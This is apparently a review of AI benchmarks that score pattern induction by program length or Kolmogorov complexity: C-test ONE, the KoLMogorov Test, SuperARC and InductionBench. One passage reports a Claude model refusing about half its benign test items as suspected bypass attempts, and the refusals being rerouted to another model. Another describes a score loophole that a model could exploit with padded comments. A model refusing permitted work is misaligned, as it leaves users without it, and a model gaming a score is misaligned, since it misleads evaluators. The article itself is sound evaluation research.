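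On the tastes item, Qwen failed without a hint because it went back to "sweet" after "bitter", the fourth taste. The hint "5 basic tastes" fixed this. The hint accounts for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens Qwen used add 10.2 bits, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. This is much less than the 131.5 bits for the full rule, because the terms shown already reveal most of the rule.

Qwen3-14B certified 51 items in this way. Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other reference machines, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

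| Reference machine | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Hardest item | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 380 bits | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 187 bits | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | 190 bits | −0.53 |

### Twelve models take the test

In the test, a model is given the start of a series and has to produce the next five terms. It gets credit only if all five are right, so a model that follows a different rule gets none unless that rule produces the same five terms. The model has three attempts at each item, and Hernández-Orallo averages the scores.

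Twelve models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, four Claude models, four Gemini models and two small open models. The Claude results need some caution because Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because the strange strings looked like efforts to bypass its safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have given about two fifths of the replies counted as Fable's.

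Success fell steadily as Kt rose on the 51 items that Qwen3-14B certified.

| Kt in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation between the items' Kt and their success rates was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always falls as Kt rises. This is a good result for a difficulty measure that Hernández-Orallo computed without using the twelve models' answers.

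He also fitted a curve to each model's results and took the point where it crosses 50% as the model's ability, which is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten of the models also appear in the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks. His ranking of those ten had a correlation of +0.76 with the index's ranking. With only ten models, ranging from cheap and fast ones to some of the strongest available, many reasonable tests would probably show similar agreement.

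Simpler measures did nearly as well as Kt. The complexity of the terms shown, measured without any rule or hint, and the number of characters in Gemini's original rule each had a correlation of −0.68 with success. Kt's advantage over the first of these measures could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The complexity of the terms shown may predict success partly because the filter makes the examiner show more terms when the rule is long, so a more complex set of terms often means a more complicated rule.

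Levin's running-time term has made little difference so far. Without it, the correlation is −0.78. The term adds less than 14 bits at the largest budget of 12,000 tokens, and would add only 20 at a million tokens. The evidence for Kt is slightly stronger on hard items. Above 101 bits, Kt had a correlation of −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

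The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from these results. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, but GPT-6 Astra, which is not included, did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even in the same harness. The published results are not enough to tell where Astra's curve would fall.

Hernández-Orallo published all the items, so developers could train newer models on them, but he also released the generator, which can produce replacements. He estimates that 100 new valid items would take about 45 hours on one graphics processor and $140 in Gemini fees. New items would still tend to use the same operations. Of the 107 valid rules, 50 take a remainder after division and 36 add up the digits of a number, so a model trained on the generator's output would learn to try those operations first.

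### What the bits measure

Each Kt value is an upper bound, because Hernández-Orallo's software tries only a few hints. For example, one series begins

yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5

and comes from reversing the name of each month, keeping three letters and adding the month's number. The winning hint was "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits. "Months reversed" costs 38.0 bits and would quite possibly have worked, but the software never tried it.

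The choice of reference machine affects Kt much more. This item has a Kt of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only a short hint while the other two needed the whole rule. But the models' ability rankings barely change, with those based on Qwen3-14B correlating at 0.99 with those based on Qwen3-8B and at 0.92 with those based on Phi-4-reasoning.

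Kt can also greatly underestimate practical difficulty, since cryptographic functions have short descriptions but are infeasible to infer. The battery contains none of these functions because Qwen can't compute them in its written reasoning, so no description of them can be certified.

#### Is 200 bits twice as much as 100?

Hernández-Orallo suggests that abilities in bits form a ratio scale, like temperatures in kelvin, where zero means none and 200 is twice as much as 100. If so, abilities measured with different reference machines should be proportional. They very nearly are, since the abilities based on Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those based on Qwen3-14B and the fitted line passes close to the origin.

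This result depends partly on the two small open models, whose abilities are near zero whichever machine sets the scale. Without them, the correlations are still high (0.94 to 0.98), but the position of zero is less certain.

Perfect proportionality would support a common zero, but it could not show that 200 bits is twice as much ability as 100, because squared bits would pass the same test. If one set of abilities is 1.46 times another, the squared values are also proportional, with a factor of about 2.13. The bits get their meaning from the link to universal search, where ten more bits mean 1,024 times as much work. Language models don't search blindly, so for them this is only a theoretical comparison.

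### Ten items above 190 bits

Hernández-Orallo claims that a weak model can produce and grade items that much stronger models mostly fail. This is plausible in principle because carrying out a rule is easier than discovering it. He defines a model's "supra-intelligence window" as the range of difficulty where its fitted success rate is below one third. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the window runs from 190 bits to the hardest item, at 380 bits.

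Only ten items lie in this range, which Hernández-Orallo describes as sparse. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27% of its attempts at these items and solved two of them on most attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for the share it would solve runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate could be well above one third. Two of the ten items also have inflated Kt values, because Qwen needed a description that spelled out whole tables. The six strongest models were right on 61% of their attempts at one of these two and 78% at the other.

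Some of the remaining items do look hard for the right reason. One pairs the snooker balls, in order of value, with numbers:

red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71, blue 81, pink 21, black 41, …

To get the number for term n, multiply n by the ball's value, square the result, add up its digits, add n, reverse the digits and halve the answer if it is even. For the fourth term, with a ball value of 4, 4 × 4 = 16, 16² = 256, 2 + 5 + 6 = 13, 13 + 4 = 17, and reversing gives 71, which is odd and so is not halved.

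The models saw 60 terms, and none of their 36 attempts was right. On at least one attempt each, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the same wrong answer: blue 27, pink 37, black 9, red 57, yellow 77. They had copied these from terms 54 to 58, the previous round of colours. A complete rule that gave this answer would have to list most of the 60 terms first, so the models had given up on working out the numbers rather than found a good alternative rule.

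The hardest item, at 380 bits, takes words in turn from four lists, spells them backwards and numbers them. The first list is clergyman, clerk, undertaker, mourner and the second is marley, past, present, future. The third is scrooge, marley, fred, cratchit and the fourth is silent, jingle, deck, joy.

The item passed the filter with 13 terms shown. The next three words, "future", "cratchit" and "joy", have not appeared by then. A solver who recognizes *A Christmas Carol* and the openings of Christmas songs might guess them, but "tim" would continue the third list about as well, and "hark" the fourth. Rules with these words would fit all 13 terms and be about as complex, so the item is questionable by the test's definition.

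Only one of the 36 attempts was correct. If the models had seen 20 terms, every word would have appeared and the first four would have repeated. The item would then have been fair, and probably quite easy. Without this item, the battery's hardest items are at 303 bits.

The top of the scale also depends on what the reference machine can carry out. Only Qwen3-14B certified the ten hardest items, and neither of the other two machines certified anything above 190 bits. This ceiling is set by the machines rather than by human ability, and raising it will take stronger reference machines, as Hernández-Orallo expects.

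### Rivals that nobody wrote down

The definition of an unquestionable item covers every possible rival, but the software can check only the rivals it has. Hernández-Orallo tested whether six written rivals per length were enough and found that, with Qwen3-14B, using any four of the six would have led to the same verdicts.

The mechanical rivals did nearly all the blocking. Gemini's rivals blocked an item in 46 of 240 checks, and in 45 of those a mechanical rival blocked it too. In practice, the filter mostly checks whether the rule is much shorter than a list of the terms shown, and it almost never rejects an item because a second sensible rule fits.

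The intended rule also has an unfair advantage over its rivals, because it is scored on whichever of several wordings takes the fewest bits, while each rival is scored only on the wording Gemini wrote. On the tastes item, one rival used four tastes and so returned to "sweet". It took at least 165 bits, well outside the limit. Yet adding the word "four" to the 131.5-bit wording of the intended rule would express the same rival, and would probably add fewer bits than the 20.6-bit tolerance. "Sweet" was also the models' most common wrong answer.

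After the results were in, Hernández-Orallo checked the battery and found three certified items whose opening terms allow a simpler reading. One of them pairs numbers with Greek letters that have lost their vowels:

1 lph, 1 bt, 2 gmm, 3 dlt, 5 psln

The five numbers shown look like the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The hidden function keeps only the last digit, but this step has no visible effect because all five numbers have one digit. The official answer continues with 8, 3, 1, 4, 5, while the Fibonacci series continues with 8, 13, 21, 34, 55. The Fibonacci rule is shorter because it leaves out a step, so a solver who prefers simple rules gets the item wrong.

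Another of the three repeats the words "mary had a little lamb", but the models received only the first five words and continued the nursery rhyme. Removing all three items strengthens the correlation between Kt and success from −0.79 to −0.84.

Items of this kind can be detected because different models give the same wrong continuation. Hernández-Orallo suggests using the reference machine's unaided answer as an additional rival, which could catch such items in advance. But this only helps when one rival is especially plausible. The Christmas item has many rivals that are about equally plausible, so models can give different answers, and their disagreement looks the same as disagreement on a hard item.

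### Does difficulty bring ambiguity with it?

Marro and colleagues had this problem in mind when they warned that people may lose the ability to tell a real challenge from an ill-posed question. A stronger objection to generated tests is that added complexity makes items ambiguous faster than it makes them challenging. A generator that keeps adding steps and exceptions would then mostly produce puzzles with no single right answer, and low scores on them would be weak evidence about the solvers' ability.

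The table groups the 107 valid items from C-test ONE by the number of transformations in their rules and shows how many in each group passed the filter with Qwen3-14B.

| Transformations | Valid items | Passed the filter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| 2 to 4 | 54 | 27 | 50% |
| 5 or more | 21 | 14 | 67% |

More complicated rules fail more often, but the failure rate doesn't keep rising. Many of the rejected items might pass if the models were given more terms. The software stops at 60 terms because Gemini can't reliably write out much longer series.

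These figures count only the ambiguity that the filter detected. The three items that Hernández-Orallo found later lie between 40 and 146 bits, which suggests that hidden ambiguity also occurs in easier items. But the Christmas item has the highest Kt, and most of its difficulty seems to come from ambiguity. The snooker item shows that a generator can also produce a rule that is difficult in itself. Ten items are too few to tell which kind of difficulty is more common among the hardest items.

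Showing more terms is only a partial solution, because the extra terms can give the answer away. One 201-bit item prints chemical symbols according to a rule that doubles two numbers in turn. By the 60th term shown to the models, every block of eight symbols was appearing twice in a row. The five terms they had to supply were in the second copy of a block, so a model could get full marks by noticing the repetition without discovering the rule.

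Marro and colleagues use a different filter in their benchmark, where AI models write mathematics questions for one another. A question enters only if its author's answer survives criticism from all the other models. Any of them can get the question thrown out by showing that it is ill-posed, for example by giving two incompatible readings. A panel of models judges the complaint, and if the panel is not unanimous, people decide.

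The advantage is that the strongest models available look for rival rules. In C-test ONE, a single mid-range model does this. A critic could have ruled out the Fibonacci item by pointing out that the ordinary series fits all five terms, which anyone could have checked in seconds. On the other hand, Marro and colleagues infer a question's difficulty from which models answer it, so they can learn little about the difficulty of a question that every model fails. Kt provides a difficulty score for such a question before any model attempts it.

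The two approaches could work together. A solver that thinks it has found a better rule could submit it, and the examiner would only have to run it on the terms shown and calculate its complexity. If the rule fitted and was simple enough, the examiner would discard the item. C-test ONE doesn't currently allow this, because solvers submit only the next five terms, not the rule behind them.

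## The KoLMogorov Test and SuperARC: scoring by program length

An examiner can also ask for the program itself instead of the terms it would print next. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a sequence of data and asks for the shortest program that prints that sequence and then stops.

### Any program that prints the data

Several rules can fit the same data without making the scoring ambiguous, because the task is to reproduce the data, not to predict what comes next. For example, the Python expression `[2**n for n in range(20)]` prints the first twenty powers of two and takes 25 characters, while the written-out list takes 89. A polynomial through all twenty points would also be correct, but its coefficients would make it long. The examiner only has to check the output and count the bits.

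The method needs a fair amount of data. For 1, 2, 4 alone, the doubling program takes 24 characters and the plain list `[1,2,4]` takes 7, so copying the numbers is the better answer, whichever rule produced them.

The score is the compression rate:

compression rate = (1 + bits in the encoded program) / (bits in the data)

A lower rate is better, and a rate above 1 means the answer is longer than the data. If the program fails to print the sequence exactly, the examiner counts the length of the raw data instead of the program's length. The extra 1 is a single bit that records which of the two was used.

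One of Yoran and colleagues' examples is a sequence of 74 numbers that takes up 592 bits. Some of the numbers count upwards in ones, threes or fives, and a few repeat an earlier stretch. The standard compression program gzip, which looks mainly for repeated strings and frequent characters, can't get below 592 bits. A program in a small language that Yoran and colleagues designed takes 320 bits, for a rate of 321/592, or about 0.54. More than half of those bits encode 22 numbers that have no pattern.

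The test also handles one kind of contamination well. Some of the data come from Wikipedia, which any language model has been trained on. But the submitted program has to print the text in plain Python, which has no copy of Wikipedia, so a model that has memorized a passage still has to write it into the program. Memorizing a short program would help, though, and Yoran and colleagues concede that models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning could end up relying on memory.

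### A best score that nobody knows

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in general nobody can determine the length of the shortest program for a sequence. The examiner can compare a solver's program for real data only with the output of compression software. For synthetic data, the examiner has the program that generated the sequence, but a solver might find a shorter one.

Yoran and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the search for shorter programs is a potential benchmark that "by definition cannot saturate". Every sequence has a shortest program, and if the best systems all came close to it, their scores would bunch together as they do on any saturated test. Unlike on other saturated tests, nobody would know why the scores had bunched. Three systems with a rate of 0.60 might have reached the limit, or they might all have missed the same pattern.

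An unknown limit also makes a single score hard to interpret. Recorded speech contains noise that no program can shorten. If 100 of the 128 bytes in a clip were pure noise, the best possible rate would be at least 0.78, so a score of 0.80 would be close to the best possible. On another type of data, 0.80 could be a poor result. The test can still rank two solvers on the same data in the same programming language, and many users want only that ranking.

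If models do get close to the limit, Yoran and colleagues propose using longer sequences, in which describing a pattern can save more bytes than the description takes up. Gzip's compression rate on one kind of audio improves from 0.966 for 16-byte pieces to 0.622 for 128-byte pieces, and to 0.398 for a whole megabyte compressed at once.

### Mostly copying

The test has a megabyte of each type of data. The audio comes from recordings of people reading aloud, in three formats: 16-bit sound, 8-bit sound and a summary of the main acoustic features. The text comes from Wikipedia and the DNA from the human genome. The models received all of this in 128-byte pieces. For the synthetic data, a generator randomly combined simple operations, such as counting, repeating, reversing and interleaving, to make sequences that average 76 bytes.

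The table shows the share of sequences that each model's programs printed correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were general-purpose models that were only prompted, while Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder-8B for the task. The third column is the length of GPT-4o's correct programs divided by the length of gzip's output.

| Data | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's length relative to gzip | Llama 3.1 405B | SeqCoder-8B |
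|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| Audio, features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o's percentages are higher for most real data than for the synthetic sequences, which have clear patterns by design, but on real data they mostly measure how reliably a model copies 128 numbers. Yoran and colleagues read 25 correct programs for each type of data and found that more than 95% of those for real data simply repeated the input, sometimes in several pieces joined together. On synthetic data, only about 20% of the correct programs were copies, so the models had usually found some of the structure.

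OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model that reasons before answering, did about as well as GPT-4o. Asking Llama 3.1 405B to think step by step raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The formula can score a model that copies the data worse than one that fails, because it counts a failed program at the length of the raw data but a correct program at its own length, even if that is longer. On 8-bit audio, Llama's correct programs were 1.67 times as long as gzip's output, and gzip's rate was 0.622. Multiplying the two gives a rate of roughly 1.04, compared with 1 for a failure, so a correct copy scored slightly worse. With 16-byte pieces, the same calculation gives about 3.1, so a model that always failed would have a much better compression rate than one that copied everything perfectly. The examiner could fix this by counting whichever is shorter, the program or the data.

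### From synthetic to real sequences

SeqCoder-8B was trained on a million synthetic sequences paired with the programs that generated them. On new sequences from the same generator, it produced a correct program 92.5% of the time, and its compression rate of 0.38 was better than gzip's. On real data, it almost never produced a correct program.

Part of this collapse may come from the generator. A synthetic program starts with at most five sequences of up to 25 numbers each, so it can print no more than 125 numbers without a pattern. A noisy 128-byte piece of audio is therefore slightly too long for any program like those SeqCoder had seen. But results on shorter pieces suggest that this limit isn't the whole explanation. On 64-byte pieces of the acoustic-feature data, versions of a smaller SeqCoder solved between 6.5% and 8.7%, compared with 76% to 87% of synthetic sequences of the same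 length.

An examiner who saw only the synthetic column would rank SeqCoder-8B far above GPT-4o, although most of its skill was specific to the generator.

The comparison of program lengths has another problem, because the two groups of models used different reference machines. The prompted models wrote Python, which the examiners compressed with gzip. SeqCoder wrote in the generator's language, and the examiners counted its bits with an encoding made for that language, which needs only log₂ N bits to name one of N functions. Yoran and colleagues found that this choice of encoding considerably affected the compression results. It doesn't affect accuracy, and SeqCoder's advantage on synthetic data is just as clear by that measure.

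GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are far behind the models of late 2026, but nobody seems to have published newer results. In June 2026 the test's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, still listed only gzip and the models from the original study. Its rules let contestants invent their own programming language if they submit a decoder that translates it into Python. The decoder's size counts towards the compressed length, but the organizers treat up to 100 kilobytes as negligible if the decoder doesn't grow with the data. For a one-megabyte data set, leaving out that much can change the compression rate by up to 0.10. The data are public, so a contestant could fill the decoder with material tailored to the data. For one-gigabyte data sets, the organizers require results that include the decoder's size.

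### Prints, index listings and rules

SuperARC, which Genewein and colleagues mentioned as a possible route beyond the human level, penalizes copying. In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues ask models for a formula or program that reproduces a short sequence. Hector Zenil, the senior author, explains the motive in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He regards the ARC puzzles as a test of whether a system behaves like a human, and considers compression a better sign of intelligence because science progresses by finding short explanations for things that looked random.

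The main ranking uses 100 binary sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sort the correct answers into three types. A print copies the sequence. An index listing, which they call "ordinal", gives the positions of the ones, so that 0100100001 becomes "ones at positions 2, 5 and 10". Any other correct answer counts as a genuine rule. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of all sequences that the model answered with rules, index listings and prints, and each δ is a compression factor between 0 and 1 for answers of that type. A model that only prints can score at most 0.01, and one that only lists positions can score at most 0.1.

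| Model | Rules | Index listings | Prints | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 has the highest score of any language model. It listed positions for every sequence, with a compression factor of 0.419, so its score is 1.000 × 0.419 / 10 = 0.042. Claude 3.5 scored 0.06 × 0.449 = 0.027 for its rules and 0.14 × 0.428 / 10 = 0.006 for its listings, for a total of 0.033. It got 80 of the 100 sequences wrong, but its score for six rules alone is more than three times Gemini's total for reproducing all 100 sequences.

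Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues defend the weights on the grounds that a print or an index listing can't predict anything, since it stops at the last digit shown. That is a good reason to prefer a rule when there is one. But some of their binary sequences are random, while the others, called "climbers", are unusually simple for their length. By the counting argument, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Copying is therefore about as good as any answer to a typical random sequence, yet it scores less than a hundredth of a point under the formula.

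### What the compression factor measures

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate complexity with two methods that Zenil and others developed earlier. The Coding Theorem Method runs a very large number of tiny programs and counts how often they output each short string. A string that makes up 1/1,024 of the outputs gets a complexity of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends this to longer strings by cutting them into blocks, then adding up the complexity of each distinct block plus log₂ of the number of times it occurs. A 10-bit block that appears eight times contributes 10 + 3 = 13 bits instead of 80.

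They then normalize the result by comparing each string with the simplest and the most complex strings of the same size. The compression factor for one answer is

δ = tanh(normalized complexity of the sequence / normalized complexity of the answer)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the ratio grows. If the answer is as complex as the sequence, the ratio is 1 and the factor is 0.762. If the answer is half as complex, the factor is 0.964, and if it is twice as complex, 0.462. The factor for each type of answer is an average over all answers of that type.

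Gemini, which printed everything, has a factor of exactly 0.762. ChatGPT-4.5, the highest-ranked language model, has a factor of 0.419, which corresponds to answers about 2.2 times as complex as the sequences. By the test's own measure, it compressed worse than a plain copy, and it ranks first among the language models only because an index listing gets ten times the weight of a print. Even the rules that Claude 3.5 found have a factor of 0.449. The ranking of the language models depends mainly on the categories and hardly at all on compression.

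Another problem is that normalization largely removes length from a score that is supposed to reward short programs. It is meant to make strings of different sizes comparable, because estimates of complexity are less reliable for short strings. But adding a long comment that repeats one character makes a program longer and also simpler *for its size*, so in principle it could raise the factor. None of the models had a reason to try this, and it doesn't explain their results, but a developer who trained a model to maximize the score might well discover it. The KoLMogorov Test doesn't have this loophole because it counts the bits directly.

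### The perfect score

The top row of the SuperARC table gives a perfect score of 1.000 to the uncomputable agent AIXI and the two complexity methods. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that their own methods "would achieve" perfect scores and excel "by design". The row therefore defines a perfect score, and the gap between 0.042 and 1.000 doesn't compare language models with a system that took the same test.

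SuperARC acknowledges that BDM's estimates depend on the block size and can miss patterns that cross the boundary between two blocks. It argues that the models failed mainly on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate, and failed so broadly that small errors wouldn't matter. It adds that a baseline that searches systematically through actual programs leads to similar conclusions. These are decent reasons to believe that the models found few rules, but they don't show that anything could score 1.000 on these sequences, as the top of the scale assumes.

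The article's claim that algorithmic information theory can "accurately predict (rather than guess) the sequence, regardless of the string's complexity" is also too strong. If a sequence comes from fair coin tosses, no method can predict the next digit correctly more than half the time on average. A program can still reproduce the digits already shown, but doing so doesn't predict the next one.

### Newer models at zero

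Fifteen of the 28 language models in the table got every binary sequence wrong. They include ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, which were among the strongest models of late 2025. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this as evidence that models can regress in basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. King's College London announced an early version of the work in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025). The announcement quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who saw the results as a sign that language models "are not converging to anything resembling general intelligence".

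The newer models thus failed at a task that several older ones completed by copying. They probably could still copy a short binary string. They may have tried to find a real formula and got a digit wrong, in which case the scoring ranks their failed attempt below copying. A model that tried to find rules for random sequences would do especially badly. The scores of zero are therefore weak evidence of regression, and they can't distinguish the fifteen models from one another.

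The table contains no model from 2026, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues promised to update an online version regularly with new ones. Zenil's view has shifted somewhat. He told Nautilus that the deep-learning school, which expects general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data, was "more right than I believed at the beginning". He also said that the systems now solving old mathematical problems are no longer language models on their own, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the same point explicitly about Fable and Astra. If they are right, SuperARC's results for older models are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

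### Binary and integer sequences

SuperARC also has 90 sequences of whole numbers, on which the models gave more genuine rules and scored significantly higher. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, suggesting that the models recognised familiar sequences and recalled their formulas. They therefore left these sequences out of the main ranking, reasoning that short binary strings are less likely to have appeared in training data with a formula attached.

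Memory probably did help. In another of their experiments, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages, and most of the correct ones just printed the sequence verbatim. But in Mathematica, it did this less on sequences of medium complexity than on the simplest ones, because Mathematica has built-in commands for many well-known sequences. Those shorter answers relied on knowledge built into the reference machine as well as the model's own knowledge.

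But integer and binary sequences also differ in how much information they can contain. Ten binary digits contain at most ten bits, while ten terms of an integer sequence can contain a hundred or more. A short formula can therefore save a lot of space on the integers but almost none on the binary digits, and a short binary string may have no rule worth finding. To separate this explanation from familiarity, an examiner would need integer sequences with clear patterns that no model had seen before.

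The KoLMogorov Test's synthetic data come close to this. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 44.7% of those sequences, and most of the correct programs that Yoran and colleagues examined used the patterns instead of copying the sequence. The models were familiar with the operations involved, such as counting and repeating, but the particular sequences were very unlikely to be in their training data. This suggests that even a 2024 model could find some rules in unfamiliar numbers, and that memorisation is only part of the reason for SuperARC's higher integer scores.

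Hernández-Orallo, whose C-test is a competitor to SuperARC, objects to falling back on binary strings at all. In C-test ONE, knowing the order of the English kings is a legitimate part of the ability being measured, while in SuperARC that sort of knowledge counts as contamination. A tester who wants to know how well a system finds patterns without cultural knowledge has a reason to prefer binary strings, but the results are a weaker guide to how it would do on problems where background knowledge matters, as it does in most of science.

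### A fixed list without a check for rivals

Hernández-Orallo also criticizes SuperARC for using a fixed inventory of sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that an examiner can easily generate new ones. They also drew repeated random samples from their 100 binary sequences and found that the scores stayed stable. This shows that the result didn't depend on a handful of sequences, but it can't show that the scores would stay the same on sequences from a different source, because every sample came from the same 100. A developer could also train on the published list before anyone replaced it.

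His remaining objection is that SuperARC, unlike the C-test, includes sequences that another rule of similar length would continue differently. This matters little for the formula score, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues count a formula as correct if it reproduces the digits shown. They also considered a version of the score that would account for several different programs for the same sequence, but decided against it because the models hardly ever produced even one correct answer.

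The objection matters more for a separate experiment in which three forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary sequences. Lag-Llama was right on 70% of the climbers, and TimeGPT-1 and Chronos on about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Because there are only two possible digits, a solver using a rival rule that disagrees with the expected answer must give the opposite digit, and it gets no credit. SuperARC used its own complexity methods as the gold standard here too.

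### Does the shortest program predict best?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues justify scoring by compression with a theorem that links compression to prediction. As with Solomonoff's method, the theoretical equivalence doesn't establish how well the shortest program predicts from a few digits. Zenil and colleagues later ran an experiment that bears on this question, although it wasn't a new run of SuperARC.

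The researchers took 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences, from four families including repeating patterns and simple recurrences, and chose 48 as hidden functions, twelve from each family. Each predictor was given the first 16 digits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. Most of the predictors used every rule that fitted the 16 digits and differed only in the weight they gave each one. For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network on the same 16 digits.

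| Weight given to each fitting rule | Digits predicted correctly | Hidden functions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 74.8% | 8 of 48 |
| Halved for each extra bit of length | 65.4% | 5 of 48 |
| Based on BDM | 64.3% | 13 of 48 |
| Based on another complexity estimate (pyCDM) | 71.7% | 18 of 48 |
| None (small neural network) | 54.4% | 0 of 48 |

Searching through explicit rules helped, since every predictor that did so beat the neural network. But the predictor that ignored simplicity got the most digits right, and Solomonoff-style weights did worse on both measures. BDM, whose perfect score defines the top of SuperARC's scale, recovered 13 of the 48 functions.

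The way the researchers chose the hidden functions probably explains much of this. A preference for short rules helps when such rules are common among the answers. Here they weren't especially common, because the researchers took equal numbers from each family and selected cases that were ambiguous after 16 digits. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the results support searching a larger set of rules but don't establish that one measure of simplicity is best.

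The KoLMogorov Test avoids this problem because favoring short programs is an explicit scoring convention. A shorter program is still the better answer even if it mispredicts the next byte of audio. Measuring prediction would require testing the programs on further data from the same source.

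## InductionBench and generated logic worlds: items with a known simplest answer

An examiner who asks for the shortest program usually can't tell how short the best answer is. But if the hidden function comes from a small enough family, a finite set of examples can determine it completely, and the examiner can know its simplest description in advance. Two tests from 2025 use such known answers. InductionBench uses functions that edit strings of letters, and a test by Yunxin Sun and Abulhair Saparov uses small invented worlds described in English.

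### A promise about the hidden function

Suppose the examiner shows 1, 2, 4 and says that the hidden function is a polynomial of degree 2 or less. Only one such polynomial passes through three points, so the next term must be 7. If the examiner says instead that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, the next term must be 8, and the first two terms are enough to determine it. In both cases, the added information leaves only one possible answer, but the solver has to trust the examiner because the three numbers fit either description.

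In E. Mark Gold's 1967 theory of language learning, whether a learner can succeed depends on the family of possible languages. The learner receives examples one at a time and guesses the hidden language after each. It identifies the language *in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Suppose a family contains every finite set of strings, plus the infinite set a, aa, aaa and so on, and the learner sees only strings that belong to the hidden language. To identify the infinite set, the learner has to guess it after seeing only finitely many strings. But those strings also form a finite set in the family. If that set is the hidden language, further examples will only repeat the same strings and never reveal the mistake. Without the infinite set, the learner could always guess exactly the strings seen so far and would eventually be right.

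A learner can often identify a function by going through a list of candidates and guessing the first one that fits the examples so far. If every input eventually appears, each wrong candidate ahead of the right one will be ruled out. However, the learner never knows when it has reached the right one, and a test can only include a finite number of examples.

A characteristic sample solves this problem. It is a finite set of examples chosen so that a particular learning algorithm will return the hidden function from any data set that contains them, whatever other examples of the function are included. In *Learning Strictly Local Subsequential Functions*, Chandlee, Eyraud and Heinz (2014) gave such an algorithm, which needs only a manageable amount of time and data, for a family of string functions that linguists use to describe sound changes. In *Very efficient learning of structured classes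 of subsequential functions from positive data*, Jardine, Chandlee and colleagues (2014) gave a faster method, which they say depends on knowing beforehand what structure all the functions in the family share.

### One rule from fifteen examples

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a test built on this theory. Its functions read a string and may replace or delete letters, depending on a few neighbouring letters. They belong to the lowest level of the subregular hierarchy, which ranks functions simpler than the full range a machine with a fixed amount of memory can compute.

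InductionBench uses three families of functions. In the first, called input strictly local, what happens to a letter depends on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it in the input. In the second, it depends on the letters already written to the output. The third works like the second but goes from right to left.

One of Hua and colleagues' functions belongs to the first family, with k = 3 and only the letters a and b. Its characteristic sample consists of all 15 strings of up to three letters, including the empty one. The function changes bab to baa and leaves the other 14 strings the same.

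A solver can work out the rule from these examples. The last b of bab changed, and it came after b and a. The letter a alone can't be the trigger, because ab and aab stay the same. So b becomes a when it follows ba. The examples also determine the output for longer strings, because what happens to a letter depends on at most the two letters before it, and every such case already appears in a string of three letters or fewer. For example, babab becomes baaaa.

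The same 15 examples would not be enough if the solver didn't know the function's family. A rule that checked for ba in the output instead of the input would give the same results on all 15 strings but turn babab into baaab, because it would already have written baaa before reaching the last b. A function that changes bab and leaves every other string alone also fits the examples. The prompt therefore tells the solver the family, the value of k and the alphabet.

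### Fit, rules and brevity

Solvers have to give the smallest set of rules that reproduces the examples. Hua and colleagues score three things:

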